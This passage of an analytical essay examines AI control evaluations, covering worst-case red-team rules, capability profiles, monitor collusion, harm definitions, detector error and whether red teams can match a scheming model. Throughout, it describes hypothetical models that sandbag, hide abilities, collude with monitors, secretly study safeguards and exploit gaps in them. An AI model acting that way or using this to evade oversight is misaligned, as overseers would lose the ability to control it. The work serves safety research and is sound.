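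The 1% figure is weak evidence about attacks on safeguards, because such an attack may need only a few good ideas, which could easily fit into a small share of new features. The post concedes that training sometimes adds abilities, often to people's surprise. It also warns that executives who learn that a model failed a costly test may dismiss the result, saying the model can do the dangerous thing because the evaluators just trained it to.

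*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes measuring a model's abilities from teaching it new ones by whether training makes behaviour already within the model's reach more likely or extends that reach. The training method alone does not settle which has happened. Good enough demonstrations can extend the model's reach, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour may only bring out abilities it already had.

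Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model has learnt from its training examples. The model predicts the answer to each example before training on it. Let *ℓᵢ* be its error on example *i* at that moment, and let *L* be the finished model's average error on new examples of the same kind. Over *n* examples, the excess description length is

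EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

The errors are measured in bits. A model that assigns equal probability to four possible answers has an error of 2 bits, and a model that assigns all the probability to the right answer has an error of 0. The total is the amount of information in the training examples that the model has learned and can use on new ones.

In a hypothetical example, two agents start by guessing among four answers, so they look equally incapable. After 1,000 examples, both have an error of 0.2 bits. One reached that level after three examples, so its EDL is 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 bits. The other kept guessing for 500 examples before it improved, so its EDL is 500 × 1.8 = 900 bits. The faster agent very likely had the skill already and only needed to learn which skill the task required, while the slower one was probably learning something new.

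Donoway and colleagues also expect teaching a model a new skill to look different from drawing out one it already has as the amount of training data grows. When a model has to learn many separate pieces before it can do a task, the information gained per example rises for a while. When the model already has the skill, a handful of examples can be enough, and further ones add little. Evaluators have to ignore what the model learns about the format of the answers, which can cause a burst of early progress unrelated to the skill.

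This is a better basis for the distinction than a general impression, but someone must still decide where, between 5 and 900 bits, training stops measuring a skill the model already has and starts teaching it a new one. The figure depends on the training method, and Donoway and colleagues present their toy models as illustrations that leave out much of what happens in a real network. A model that resisted the training might learn slowly and so appear to lack a skill it was hiding. The calculation also needs many examples with known answers, which evaluators have for execution but not for planning.

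Shlegeris's simpler precaution is to keep the training tasks well apart from the test tasks. Redwood Research points out that the less the two sets have in common, the more easily a model can do its best in training and hold back only in the test. The precaution therefore lowers the risk of teaching the model too much but raises the risk that evaluators will miss some of its abilities.

### The profile has to come from somewhere

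The best reply from defenders of worst-case rules is that evaluators must draw up the profile by testing a model that may be hiding its abilities. Evaluators wanted the profile so that they could stop guessing about the attacker, but when the library's agent fails to find the pattern in 200 trials, it may be unable to find it or unwilling to show that it can. More trials make the failure rate more precise but don't reveal which explanation is right. Evaluators still have to judge whether the agent was really trying, which is much like judging how realistic the red team is.

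Even with a perfect profile of the model's abilities, evaluators would still have to decide what the red team may do. Suppose the agent finds the pattern in 60 of 200 trials and hides nothing, and an attack on the catalogue succeeds 3% of the time with the staff manual and 0.5% without it. Evaluators could report three different success rates from the same measurement of the agent. If they give the red team the manual in every run, they report 3%. If they give it the manual in 30% of runs, to match the measured rate, they report 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 1.25%. If they decide that an agent which usually fails to find the pattern does not know it, they withhold the manual and report 0.5%. AISI lists detailed justifications for matching evaluations to capabilities among the research still to be done.

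Evaluators can at least make these decisions before they know which answer will suit the developer. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* suggests that they declare the model's capability profile beforehand and appoint a referee who can veto any strategy that exceeds it. This would answer part of Shlegeris's worry about favourable evidence, because a developer could no longer decide after a successful attack that the model was too weak to carry it out. These measures would not help if the declared profile was wrong, and the referee would still have to judge how hard each strategy would be for the model.

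A developer can also allow for error by giving the attacker somewhat more ability than the profile shows. If the agent finds the pattern in 30% of trials, the evaluators might assume 50%. Shlegeris's objection to crediting a model with 60% of the optimal attacker's success applies here too, because the evaluators would have to justify a margin of 20 percentage points rather than 5 or 40. To do that, they would need a record of how far off earlier profiles had been.

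### A record of predictions

Such a record could settle much of the dispute. Before testing ends, the developer would state what its profile implies about the model's later behaviour, with an error range for each ability. It might predict that the agent will find the review pattern in 20% to 40% of trials on new catalogues, or that the agent's unaided plans will succeed at most 2% of the time. A separate team would then measure the same quantities using different tasks and, if possible, better elicitation methods.

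If the developer makes twenty independent predictions and claims 90% confidence in each range, about eighteen of the results should fall inside. If only twelve do, the claimed confidence is almost certainly false, because true 90% ranges would capture twelve or fewer results only about four times in 10,000. The direction of the errors also matters, because a profile that repeatedly overstates a model's abilities wastes money, while repeatedly understating them makes unsafe deployments look safe.

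METR made a prediction of roughly this kind in its report on February and March 2026. It expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months, and it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. If that assessment found no change, the result would count against the prediction. But METR gave no figure for the increase, so a modest rise could be read as either supporting the prediction or contradicting it.

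Good predictions about ordinary models would not be enough, since a model that hid an ability from the first team might also hide it from the second. The record would have to include models in which researchers had deliberately concealed an ability, so that they could check whether the profile revealed it. Developers might well succeed with some abilities and fail with others. If their profiles reliably predicted what a model knew about its safeguards but not how well it could plan around them, evaluators would have good reason to match the red team's knowledge to the model's but still assume the worst about its planning.

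## The case that the rules move judgment instead of removing it

Worst-case rules and capability profiles both specify how strong evaluators should make the attacker. Evaluators must still decide which other models they can rely on to watch it, what it must do for the safeguards to fail, and how closely the test has to resemble the real job. Critics who think the rules only move judgment point to decisions like these. In their view, a worst-case rule settles some questions about realism, leaves others open, and occasionally creates a new one.

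Proponents concede much of this. In his defence of conservative assumptions, written for Redwood Research, Shlegeris titles one section "You can't completely escape from methodological messiness". He says his argument from simplicity would be much stronger if those assumptions had no methodological problems of their own.

Still, some of the remaining decisions may have a conservative default that evaluators can adopt without argument or expert opinion. For a default to work, evaluators must know which answer is more cautious, and some useful deployments must still be able to pass the evaluation. The assumption that the attacker knows the safeguards meets both conditions, but several of the decisions below meet only one.

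### Which models count as trusted

Developers often want one AI model to watch another because people can't read everything a fleet of agents does. Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned monitor could collude with the model it watches. They therefore expect the designers of a control evaluation to justify which models they treat as *trusted*, meaning models the evaluators are willing to assume are not scheming. The label describes the evaluators' confidence, so an untrusted model may still be well behaved.

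The conservative default is to trust no model at all. If the library's screening software relies on a trusted model, librarians following this default might have to check all 50,000 monthly changes themselves. At two minutes each, that would take about 1,667 hours a month, while the agents save 250 hours.

Evaluators could instead trust only models too weak to scheme, but weak models tend to make poor monitors. Suppose a weak model notices 60% of harmful changes, while a strong one notices 90% if it is honest and none if it colludes. If *c* is the probability that the strong model colludes, it notices more on average when

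90% × (1 − c) > 60%,

which holds when *c* is below one third. The relevant probability is the one that applies if the agent is scheming, because a control evaluation assumes that it is. If the same company trained both models in similar ways, whatever went wrong with the agent may well have gone wrong with the monitor. The evaluators set out to avoid estimating how likely a model is to scheme, and now they have to estimate it for the monitor.

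Shlegeris calls the evaluation of trust very messy and suspects that the concept will not be robust enough to use by the time control is important. *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats* proposes that control evaluations should bound a deployed model's worst behaviour in general, since a model can also acquire harmful aims from poisoned training data, or act like a schemer only some of the time. Under that definition, nobody has to argue over whether a failure was scheming. But it makes trust harder to establish, because a model too weak to scheme may still have learnt harmful aims from poisoned data.

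### What counts as the harmful act

Milder acts usually get past safeguards more easily than serious ones. Suppose the library's rules only forbid the agent to "damage the catalogue", and that a misplaced comma gets through 60% of the time, a wrong date 20%, and the deletion of a manuscript's entry 1%. A red team that wants as many successes as possible will concentrate on commas. The evaluators will then report a risk of 60%, and the blue team will start by trying to prevent misplaced commas, even though the evaluation will have revealed little about the deletion of manuscript entries.

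A strong red team makes this problem worse because it will find the mildest act that the judge accepts, whereas a careless one might try a mixture of acts, some of them serious. The result then depends heavily on exactly which acts the definition of failure covers. *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research*, a post by a researcher at Redwood, gives an example from software. If the rules define failure as inserting a security vulnerability, the red team has a strong incentive to look for the weakest flaw that could qualify. Redwood avoided this in two of its studies by defining failure objectively.

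The library's original rule, which counts manuscript entries that disappear unnoticed, is objective in the same way, and any two teams would get the same count. But an agent could leave an entry in place and change its shelf number so that nobody could find the manuscript, and the evaluators would record no harm. They can add shelf numbers to the definition, but they can't be sure they have thought of every kind of harm. The conservative default would be to count every change that might be harmful, but that would include changes to commas again, and every useful agent would fail.

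Evaluators also have to decide which outcomes count as safe. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* counts catching the AI in the act as a win for the safeguards, because the discovery would make serious misalignment clear and a shutdown far more likely. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about how people would respond. If the library's managers would blame a software fault and restart the agent, catching it once should not count for much.

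A rule can settle how to count repeated attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. It examines a study in which one jailbreak method was counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the other method had only one response. An attack that works 1% of the time would score 98% on the first count and 1% on the second.

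In a control evaluation, the safeguards may catch the model before it succeeds. If the model has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of being caught on each attempt, and it keeps trying, its chance of succeeding before it is caught is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. Evaluators can avoid ambiguity between the 1% and 17% figures by counting successes per deployment rather than per attempt, as the library did when it simulated whole months.

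### Whether the test can recognise harm

A test's detector can miss even a well-defined harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then gave the same outputs to eight automated evaluators, ranging from a search for refusal phrases to language models with scoring instructions. On 520 responses from one model, one evaluator put the attack success rate at 1.9%, another at 7.7%, and a human annotator at 5.0%. The two automated evaluators also disagreed about which of two models was weaker, although one of the differences was not statistically significant after correction.

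The evaluators agreed unanimously on 928 of the 1,040 responses from the two models, but most of those 928 were obviously harmless. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator had labelled as successful attacks.

These were jailbreak tests with one annotator, and a missing catalogue entry is much easier to recognise than a harmful paragraph. Some of the disagreement also came from plain mistakes. One evaluator flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Evaluators can measure mistakes of that kind and correct for them. Let *h* be the true rate of harm, *d* the share of harmful runs that the detector flags, and *f* the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. In the simplest case Chouldechova and colleagues consider, the measured rate is on average

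d × h + f × (1 − h).

Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, and the detector flags 90% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.45% + 0.995%, or about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. Evaluators who know both flagging rates can work backwards to 0.5%. A skilled red team may also learn to trigger false alarms, which errs on the safe side by making the estimate too high. Harm that the detector misses makes the estimate too low, and no conservative assumption about the attacker's planning corrects this.

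The error rates have to be measured on the system under test. In an example constructed by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally harmful and a detector classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. But it gives them average success rates of 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Human raters have a similar problem. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts rating answers about mental health disagreed more about some models' answers than others'.

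### When people may replace an objective check

Some harms can't be checked against a list. If the agent rewrites the note on a manuscript's past owners, somebody has to read it and decide whether it is misleading. The library would ask its librarians, but they are also one of the safeguards. A false note that fools them during the month will probably fool them again when they score the test, and the evaluators will then record a success even though the librarians failed to catch the note.

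The evaluators can estimate how often this happens by planting false notes. If the librarians find 70 of 100 planted notes, and 6 of the agent's notes in 1,000 simulated months, the corrected number is 6/0.7, or about 9. This correction assumes that the agent's notes are as easy to spot as the planted ones. If the librarians notice only 30% of the agent's notes, the right number is 20. The evaluators' choice of which notes to plant can therefore more than double the estimate.

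Judgments also depend on the annotator's expertise. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Singapore's AI Safety Institute describes a related difficulty in *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, which covers a joint exercise by several governments' institutes. Human and automated assessments may be inconsistent because people have different opinions about a task and its context.

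A conservative default, which counts doubtful cases as harm, works some of the time. If reviewers find four clear cases of harm and three doubtful ones in 1,000 runs, the evaluators can count all seven and report 0.7%. If the limit is 1%, nobody needs to discuss the doubtful cases. But with forty doubtful cases, the same rule gives 4.4%, and people have to argue about which ones count. The default also doesn't correct cases that reviewers confidently misjudge.

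### Which advantages make the red team too strong

The worst-case rule lets the red team prepare for as long as it likes, which raises the question of how much preparation is absurd. Shlegeris worries about automated searches for inputs that reliably mislead AI models. If a red team taught its attacker the results, the attacker might become much more capable than anyone should expect a real model to be.

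The default is to allow the search anyway, and the result would still be an upper bound. But if the search defeats every safeguard that uses an AI monitor, the evaluators will report an attack success rate near 100% for all of them, and the developer won't learn which to build. As a compromise, the red team could practise against a different version of the monitor from the one in the test. Suppose the attack succeeds 90% of the time after practice on the exact monitor, 12% after practice on a close relative and 3% after practice on an unrelated model. The judge has to decide which kind of practice the real attacker could have had, and can't use the worst-case rule to decide, because applying it always gives the 90% figure.

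The red team's instructions also matter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports simulations in which different instructions for automated red teaming led to different attacks and exposed different harms. As an easy default, evaluators can try several sets of instructions, pick the one that produces the strongest attack, and rerun that attack on new inputs so that a lucky result does not inflate the estimate. They must still decide when to stop writing instructions, which is part of the wider question of red-team competitiveness.

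### Whether the test tasks represent deployment

Good test tasks are hard to make. According to *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research*, researchers must be able to check both whether the agent did its job and whether it did any harm. The job must also be difficult enough that a weaker, trusted model would do it much worse. Otherwise the developer could use the weaker model and would not need to control the stronger one.

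The harmful act should fit naturally into the work. In one of Redwood's studies, the act required internet access, which few of the ordinary tasks needed, so a safeguard could do well by treating any use of the internet as suspicious. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a different harmful act for each task. But then they have to tell the attacker which act to attempt each time, and a real model would get no such message. They also risk learning the list of harmful acts as they revise their safeguards, which makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard has improved or merely suits the list.

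The post's objection to taking tasks from records of agents' real work was that agents at the time had too little autonomy, and too little access to anything dangerous, for those records to resemble the situations that worried its author. That objection has weakened since METR found in early 2026 that AI companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments.

Differences between test and deployment can have large effects. UK AISI reports that in a joint exercise on AI agents, the best safety pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. An earlier exercise with conversational tasks produced rates of up to about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the type of task may explain only part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that conversational results hold for agents.

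Evaluators can measure how closely test tasks resemble real ones by training a classifier to tell real catalogue corrections from invented ones. If it is right half the time, it has found no difference. If it is right 95% of the time, somebody must work out whether the difference is important, such as an absence of rare manuscripts, or trivial, such as tidier spelling. Evaluators can set a conservative default for differences they already know about, for example by simulating the library's busiest month with its least experienced staff, but not for differences that nobody has thought of.

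### How much risk is acceptable

No assumption about the attacker determines how much risk is acceptable. The most conservative limit is zero, which would rule out every deployment. Even a precise limit, such as Shlegeris's 1% for the risk of an AI takeover, needs a scope. If ten companies each impose an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A regulator would have to say whether the limit applies to a model, a company or an industry, and over what period. After that, comparing the estimate with the limit is mechanical. But the choice of limit depends on what people stand to gain and lose, and evaluators have no special authority over that.

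The table sorts these decisions by what it would take to settle them.

| Class | Decision | What settles it, or why nothing does |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolved by a rule | The attacker's plan, knowledge and coordination | Assume the best for the attacker |
| Dissolved by a rule | How to count repeated attempts | Count successes per deployment |
| Dissolved by a rule | A few doubtful cases of harm | Count them all as harm |
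| Turned into a measurement | How often the detector errs | Test it on known cases from the same system |
| Turned into a measurement | How often human reviewers miss harm | Plant examples, then correct the count |
| Turned into a measurement | How far test tasks differ from real ones | See whether a classifier can tell them apart |
| Left to judgment | Which models to trust | Trusting none usually costs too much |
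| Left to judgment | Which outcomes are harmful, and which are safe | A broad definition rewards trivial acts, and a narrow one misses serious ones |
| Left to judgment | Which advantages are unrealistic | Allowing all of them may fail every safeguard |
| Left to judgment | Which planted examples are fair, and which differences between test and deployment matter | The measurements cannot choose their own comparisons |
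| Left to judgment | How much risk to accept | A limit of zero forbids deployment |

### Fewer judgments, in plainer view

Defenders of worst-case rules can accept the whole table and still recommend the rules. Most of the decisions in the last class arise under any control evaluation. A team that matches its attacker to a capability profile also has to choose trusted models, define harm and set a limit, so it is a little unfair to say that the worst-case rule moved these judgments. Only the question of unrealistic advantages clearly became harder under the rule. In return, evaluators no longer have to estimate the attacker's planning, knowledge and coordination.

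The remaining judgments are also easier to inspect. A reviewer can read a definition of harm before the test and object that it ignores shelf numbers, but she has little way to check a researcher's impression that the model is a poor strategist. Shlegeris wanted standards that are clearer and harder to game, and standards can be both without being purely mechanical.

But one judgment can matter more than several others combined. In the earlier example, disagreement about the attacker's planning and knowledge moved the estimate between about 1% and 7%. In the library, the definition of harm alone moves it between 1% and 60%, and the strong red team that the rule requires is the most likely to exploit a bad definition. The defenders' reply is a good reason to use worst-case rules, but it doesn't entitle a regulator to assume that another competent team would have reported the same figure.

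### Giving the same rules to different teams

Several teams could test that assumption by evaluating the same model and safeguards under the same written rules, without seeing each other's work. If the rules were fully mechanical, the results would differ only by chance. Suppose five teams each simulate 1,000 months and report risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%. The average is 4%, and chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. The standard deviation of these five results is about 3.2 points, so most of the variation must come from what the teams did differently.

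The teams could then exchange parts of their work to find the cause. If Team A's detector scores Team B's runs differently from Team B's own detector, the teams differ in how they recognise harm. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) uses a version of this check for automated red teaming, applying two evaluators to the same responses and flagging the kinds of attack on which they often disagree, without assuming that either is right. If the teams agree on the scoring but one has found a better plan, they have less to argue about, because a worst-case rule requires the stronger attack. Agreement would not prove the estimate correct, since all five teams might have missed the same plan.

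No one appears to have published a replication of this kind for a control evaluation. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the nearest equivalent, a pilot in October and November 2024. Institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same model on the same public benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, Singapore first got a score of 89.9% and the United States got 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and traced the differences to how they extracted the model's answers and how much they let it write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, and the British score was 94.8%.

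On a reading comprehension test, the scores were 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7, and there was no such bug. The institutes had deliberately written different prompts to see how much the prompts mattered, and the American institute had spent extra time improving its own. Deciding how much effort to put into a prompt is a judgment about elicitation. These tests had answer keys, no attacker and no safeguards, so teams running a control evaluation could diverge in many more places.

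A later joint exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, and the other participants analysed the results in their own languages. France and Korea also ran variations of their own. This arrangement was useful for comparing human and automated scoring, but it could not show whether independent teams would have built the same test. When the researchers calculated how often people and automated judges disagreed, they excluded runs that fitted none of their pass or fail categories. Such runs were often hard even for people to assess, so a replication of a control evaluation would do better to keep them in.

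The library's evaluators could run a cheap first trial by sending four other teams the records of 200 finished runs, including doubtful ones, with only the written definition of harm to guide them. If the teams disagreed about thirty of the runs, the evaluators would know to rewrite the definition before paying anyone to repeat the whole test.

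## Whether a red team can be shown to match a scheming model

Five teams that agree on a result may all have missed a plan that a scheming model might find. This doesn't matter if the model would also have missed the plan, or would have found nothing better than what the teams tried. Researchers call this condition *red-team competitiveness*. *Control evaluations for safety cases*, a draft from the researchers behind the original AI control paper, says the red team should cause the test's stand-in for harm about as well as a real misaligned model could cause the harm itself.

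It is hard to show that a red team matches a scheming model because the model may perform badly on purpose and hide its best plans, as the library's agent might.

### The best strategy tried and the best strategy possible

The worst-case rule rests on the fact that no model can do better than the best strategy open to it. But a test only reports the best strategy that somebody tried. Let *M* be the success rate of the best possible strategy, *b* the rate of the red team's best, and *m* the rate of the one the model would use. Then

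b ≤ M and m ≤ M,

and neither inequality tells the evaluators whether *b* or *m* is larger.

Suppose the best possible attack on the library's catalogue succeeds 20% of the time, the best attack the model would find succeeds 5% of the time, and the red team's best succeeds 1% of the time. The evaluators report 1%, a fifth of the model's true rate. If the red team had found an attack that succeeds 6% of the time, the report would have slightly overstated the risk from the model, even though 6% is far below 20%. A red team therefore only has to do at least as well as the model, which is much easier than finding the best possible attack. However, the evaluators can measure only the red team's success rate, not the model's.

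More testing reduces one kind of uncertainty and leaves the other alone. If a strategy never succeeds in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 300 trials this gives about 1%, and for 3,000 trials about 0.1%. These figures describe the statistical uncertainty about the strategy that the red team tried. A strategy that nobody tried might succeed 20% of the time, and the evaluators could test the original strategy for years without discovering this.

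If the evaluators think there is a 10% chance that the agent would find the second strategy, then after 300 trials the risk could be as high as

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

After 3,000 trials the figure is about 2.1%, and further trials cannot bring it below 2%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the 10%, which is a guess about what the agent would think of.

The evaluators would do better to spread the 300 trials over thirty strategies, with ten trials each. A strategy that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten trials. The evaluators can then test the promising strategies more thoroughly. This only helps with strategies the red team has thought of.

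### Why people with time should have the advantage

*Control evaluations for safety cases* compares the contest between a red team and a scheming model to one between a research department and a single pass through a neural network. The scheming model has less time to reason step by step, less information about the safeguards, and little or no chance to practise against them. The red team has weeks to plan and practise, and trusted AI models can help it write the demonstrations that teach the model the attack.

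Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt describe another advantage that a red team has over a scheming model in the AXRP podcast interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024). They compare the model with a spy on the company's staff. The spy can go home in the evening and study the latest ways of defeating AI safeguards on a private laptop, but the model probably can't. A red team can do the same research as freely as the spy, with the company's permission.

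The size of the advantage depends on how rare good ideas are. Suppose one idea in 200 would defeat the library's safeguards. A red team that tests 600 ideas has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. An agent that thinks of ten ideas in the middle of a task has about a 5% chance of thinking of at least one that works, and it has no safe way to find out which.

The draft guesses that a red team which tries reasonably hard will capture most of the value of a control evaluation, and is somewhat worried about giving the red team too much. AISI seems to share this worry. In the talk *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, AISI researcher Soto (2025) names finding realistic upper limits on the red team's abilities as one of three main challenges, because any ability beyond those limits makes the safeguards more expensive.

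All this assumes that the model has not secretly done its own research on the safeguards. The draft imagines a six-month deployment in which agents do 200 million tasks, each of which would take a person two hours, or about 200,000 person-years of work in total. If the agents could secretly divert 0.1% of that work to studying the safeguards and pass on what they learnt, they would have 200 person-years of preparation. A red team of twenty working for six months would have ten. In the podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt similarly point out that the spies are a small share of the staff, while the schemers would be doing a large share of the work. Shlegeris thought it unclear which posed the greater threat.

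The draft therefore sets conditions on how the agents may remember and share their work. Their long-term memory should consist of documents that people can read, and the developer should estimate how much the agents could hide in them. The draft concedes that a control evaluation cannot demonstrate safety if the developer cannot make that amount small enough. The case of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents makes this condition look more demanding, because even when a developer can read written messages like theirs, somebody has to be reading them.

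A developer may have good reasons to expect a competitive red team without having shown that its particular red team is competitive. Balesni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers had not confidently satisfied many of the assumptions behind safety arguments about scheming, and that doing so would require progress on several open research problems. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expected the claim about the red team to be difficult to justify, since no red team is likely to consider every strategy. They settled for a red team that is "sufficiently competitive" with the AI system and with any people who might misuse it.

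### Must the red team find every strategy?

Critics of the control agenda doubt that "sufficiently" can be good enough. They are answering a claim by Redwood Research that evaluators can check robustly whether a set of safeguards controls a model, because the check requires only an evaluation of the model's capabilities and not of its aims. The objection has four steps:

1. A control evaluation can be no better than the evaluators' knowledge of what the model is able to do.
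2. That knowledge is patchy. A model may be able to reach the same end in several ways, and failure at some of them is weak evidence that it would fail at the others.
3. The model needs only one way that the evaluators overlooked.
4. The evaluators must therefore either test every way or measure the underlying ability directly, and they can do neither.

Defenders of control accept the first step and much of the second, but they reject the inference from the third to the fourth. *Control evaluations for safety cases* argues that the red team need not find every failure a scheming model could find, as long as the ones it does find are as likely to succeed as the model's. Suppose twenty strategies look equally promising in advance, and the red team tests nineteen and the safeguards stop them all. The safeguards will very probably stop the twentieth too, if nobody tailored them to the other nineteen.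 On this view, a representative sample of the best strategies is enough, provided the safeguards are general.

Evaluators can partly check the proviso. They show the blue team fifteen of the strategies, let it improve the safeguards, and then run the other five. If the safeguards stop 96% of attempts with the strategies the blue team has seen and 94% with the unseen ones, they are probably general. If they stop only 60% with the unseen ones, the blue team has fixed weaknesses specific to the fifteen it saw. The five must stay secret, and they are no longer a fair test once the blue team has used the results to improve the safeguards.

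The red team's nineteen failures do not, on their own, show that a scheming model would also fail. Even if the team had drawn its strategies at random from all those available, the result would be consistent with about 15% of strategies being able to defeat the safeguards. Sampling can show that weaknesses are uncommon, but a scheming model does not choose its strategy at random, and it needs to find only one weakness.

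The argument therefore has to rely mostly on an explanation of why the safeguards would work against strategies outside the sample. Such an explanation is sometimes available. If the library compares the catalogue each night with a copy that the agent cannot alter, and a librarian reads the list of missing entries, it hardly matters how the agent removed an entry. The critics' third step fails for removed entries, because every removal appears on the list. It still holds for changes that no such comparison would reveal, such as a plausible but false note about a manuscript's past owners.

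Defenders of control have a second reply, which applies to safeguards that are not general. If the safeguards stop nineteen of the twenty strategies and the model can't tell which one they miss, it has to guess. It then has a one in twenty chance of succeeding, and otherwise the developer catches it, so trying is a bad bet for a model that gets only one attempt.

That is a reasonable account of the situation a real model might be in, but it does not fit well with the worst-case rule. A model that knows the safeguards exactly and plans optimally would go straight to the twentieth strategy. Evaluators can assume that the attacker knows where the weakness is, or they can lower their risk estimate because it may not know, but they can't do both in one estimate. If they lower the estimate, they have to defend a figure for what the model knows, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

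The critics ask too much when they demand that evaluators test everything. But the defenders' argument works best for safeguards whose success does not depend on the attacker's method, where the red team's imagination matters least.

### Strategies that no human would think of

The calculation with 600 ideas assumes that the team and the agent draw from the same pool. If the agent draws from a different pool, the 600 tests provide no evidence about the agent's ideas, because a sample is representative only of the pool it comes from.

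*Control evaluations for safety cases* calls this possibility *far-from-human methods*. The model's abilities may differ from a person's without being better overall. It might do badly with the plan that people wrote for it but well with a strange one of its own. The safeguards are also more likely to miss strange methods, because people designed them with known threats in mind, review the suspicious cases, and produce many of the examples that automated monitors learn from.

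The model also doesn't have to be better than people at the skill overall. An agent that understood the librarians less well than their colleagues do might still have one odd way of phrasing requests that nearly always got them approved.

One defender of control research guessed that there was a 10% to 20% chance that the first transformatively useful AI systems would have an ability so unlike anything people would think of that the safeguards would fail to generalise to it. The defender also thought good warning signs were quite likely. If a strategy based on such an ability succeeded 20% of the time, as in the earlier example, that chance would add 2 to 4 percentage points of risk. A developer that wants to promise a risk below 1% cannot ignore this, and more trials of human strategies will not reduce it.

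The draft proposes several ways to test for the problem. For example, a developer could give the red team, but not the blue team, access to experts with a very unusual approach. The library might recruit professional puzzle-setters who have never used a catalogue. If the safeguards also stop their attacks, that is better evidence that the safeguards generalize than a test with a third group of librarians would provide, but it is still evidence about human attackers.

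Evaluators could also act as if the model has an ability that they suspect but can't elicit. For example, if they think the model may know of a flaw in the software around it, they can tell it about a comparable flaw during the test and see whether it can use the information. This protects only against abilities that someone has suspected.

A third proposal tests the model's inventiveness. The evaluators choose a problem that people find very hard even with plenty of time, such as judging whether a recently settled mathematical conjecture is true, and train the model to answer immediately. Success would suggest that the model might also outdo the red team at tasks for which nobody has good training examples. Failure would be less informative, because a model that is poor at judging mathematical conjectures can still be inventive at other tasks.

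Showing that a red team matches a scheming model should get harder as models become more capable, because human attacks are a good test only while people are better than models at devising them. This is a plausible reason for control not to come last in the order that Clymer and colleagues expect. They expect developers to rely first on the argument that their systems are unable to cause a catastrophe, then on control, then on evidence that the systems are trustworthy, and eventually on the advice of credible AI systems.

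Developers could track how close that point is by asking successive trusted models to plan attacks on the same test safeguards without help, and comparing the results with those of a human team. Suppose the models' plans succeed 5% of the time in the first year, 12% in the second and 26% in the third, while the human team's success rate rises from 30% to 33%. Developers should not then assume that the human team will match the fourth year's model. They would get this warning late if the model under test is much stronger than any model they trust.

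### Matching what the model can bring out in itself

Critics sometimes also set the bar too high by expecting a red team to match abilities that a model may have but that neither it nor anyone else can yet use. Researchers three years from now, with better prompts, tools and training methods, might get much more out of the same model than today's red team does. Today's red team could never show that it had matched those future results.

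A control evaluation doesn't need this, because the attacker is the model as it is during deployment. *Control evaluations for safety cases* sets the standard at what a scheming model could do with actions it has never tried before, so the red team has to match the model's self-elicitation. The model must use its abilities on the first attempt, in the middle of other work, without making this obvious. It may not even be able to write out its reasoning, since someone might read it.

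Suppose the library's agent would succeed 5% of the time on its own. Today's red team gets it to 12%, and researchers in 2029 will get the same model to 45%. For a deployment next month, 12% is a safe estimate because it is above 5%, and the 45% doesn't matter. It would matter if someone stole the model and kept it until 2029, but the attacker would then be the thief rather than the agent.

If models become better at self-elicitation, as *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* predicts, the gap between 5% and 12% may close. The same change could help the red team. If a model needs only a slight push to use an ability, a handful of good examples may be enough to draw it out. The draft also suggests that abilities that are hard for evaluators to reach may be hard for the model to reach too. This is a hope, and the draft says it depends on the models' architecture.

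*Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* likewise holds that red teaming does not necessarily require solving elicitation completely. That seems right if the safeguards leave some margin. A red team that elicits 80% of what the model can do will report a risk of 4% when the true risk is 5%. This error would not change the decision of a developer whose limit is 10%, but a developer whose limit is 4.5% would approve a deployment it should reject. Evaluators also have no direct way to learn whether their red team has elicited 80% of what the model can do or only 20%.

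The developer's own improvements can also raise the standard. Clymer and colleagues point out that a red team is unlikely to find the best possible scaffolding for a task. They suggest that developers either argue that advances in scaffolding will be too small to make the system dangerous, or watch for such advances and reassess.

### When to stop searching

The procedure of Balesni and colleagues ends when the red team runs out of proposals, so a tired or unimaginative team ends it sooner than a good one would. Evaluators need evidence that a better team, or the model, would not have made more proposals.

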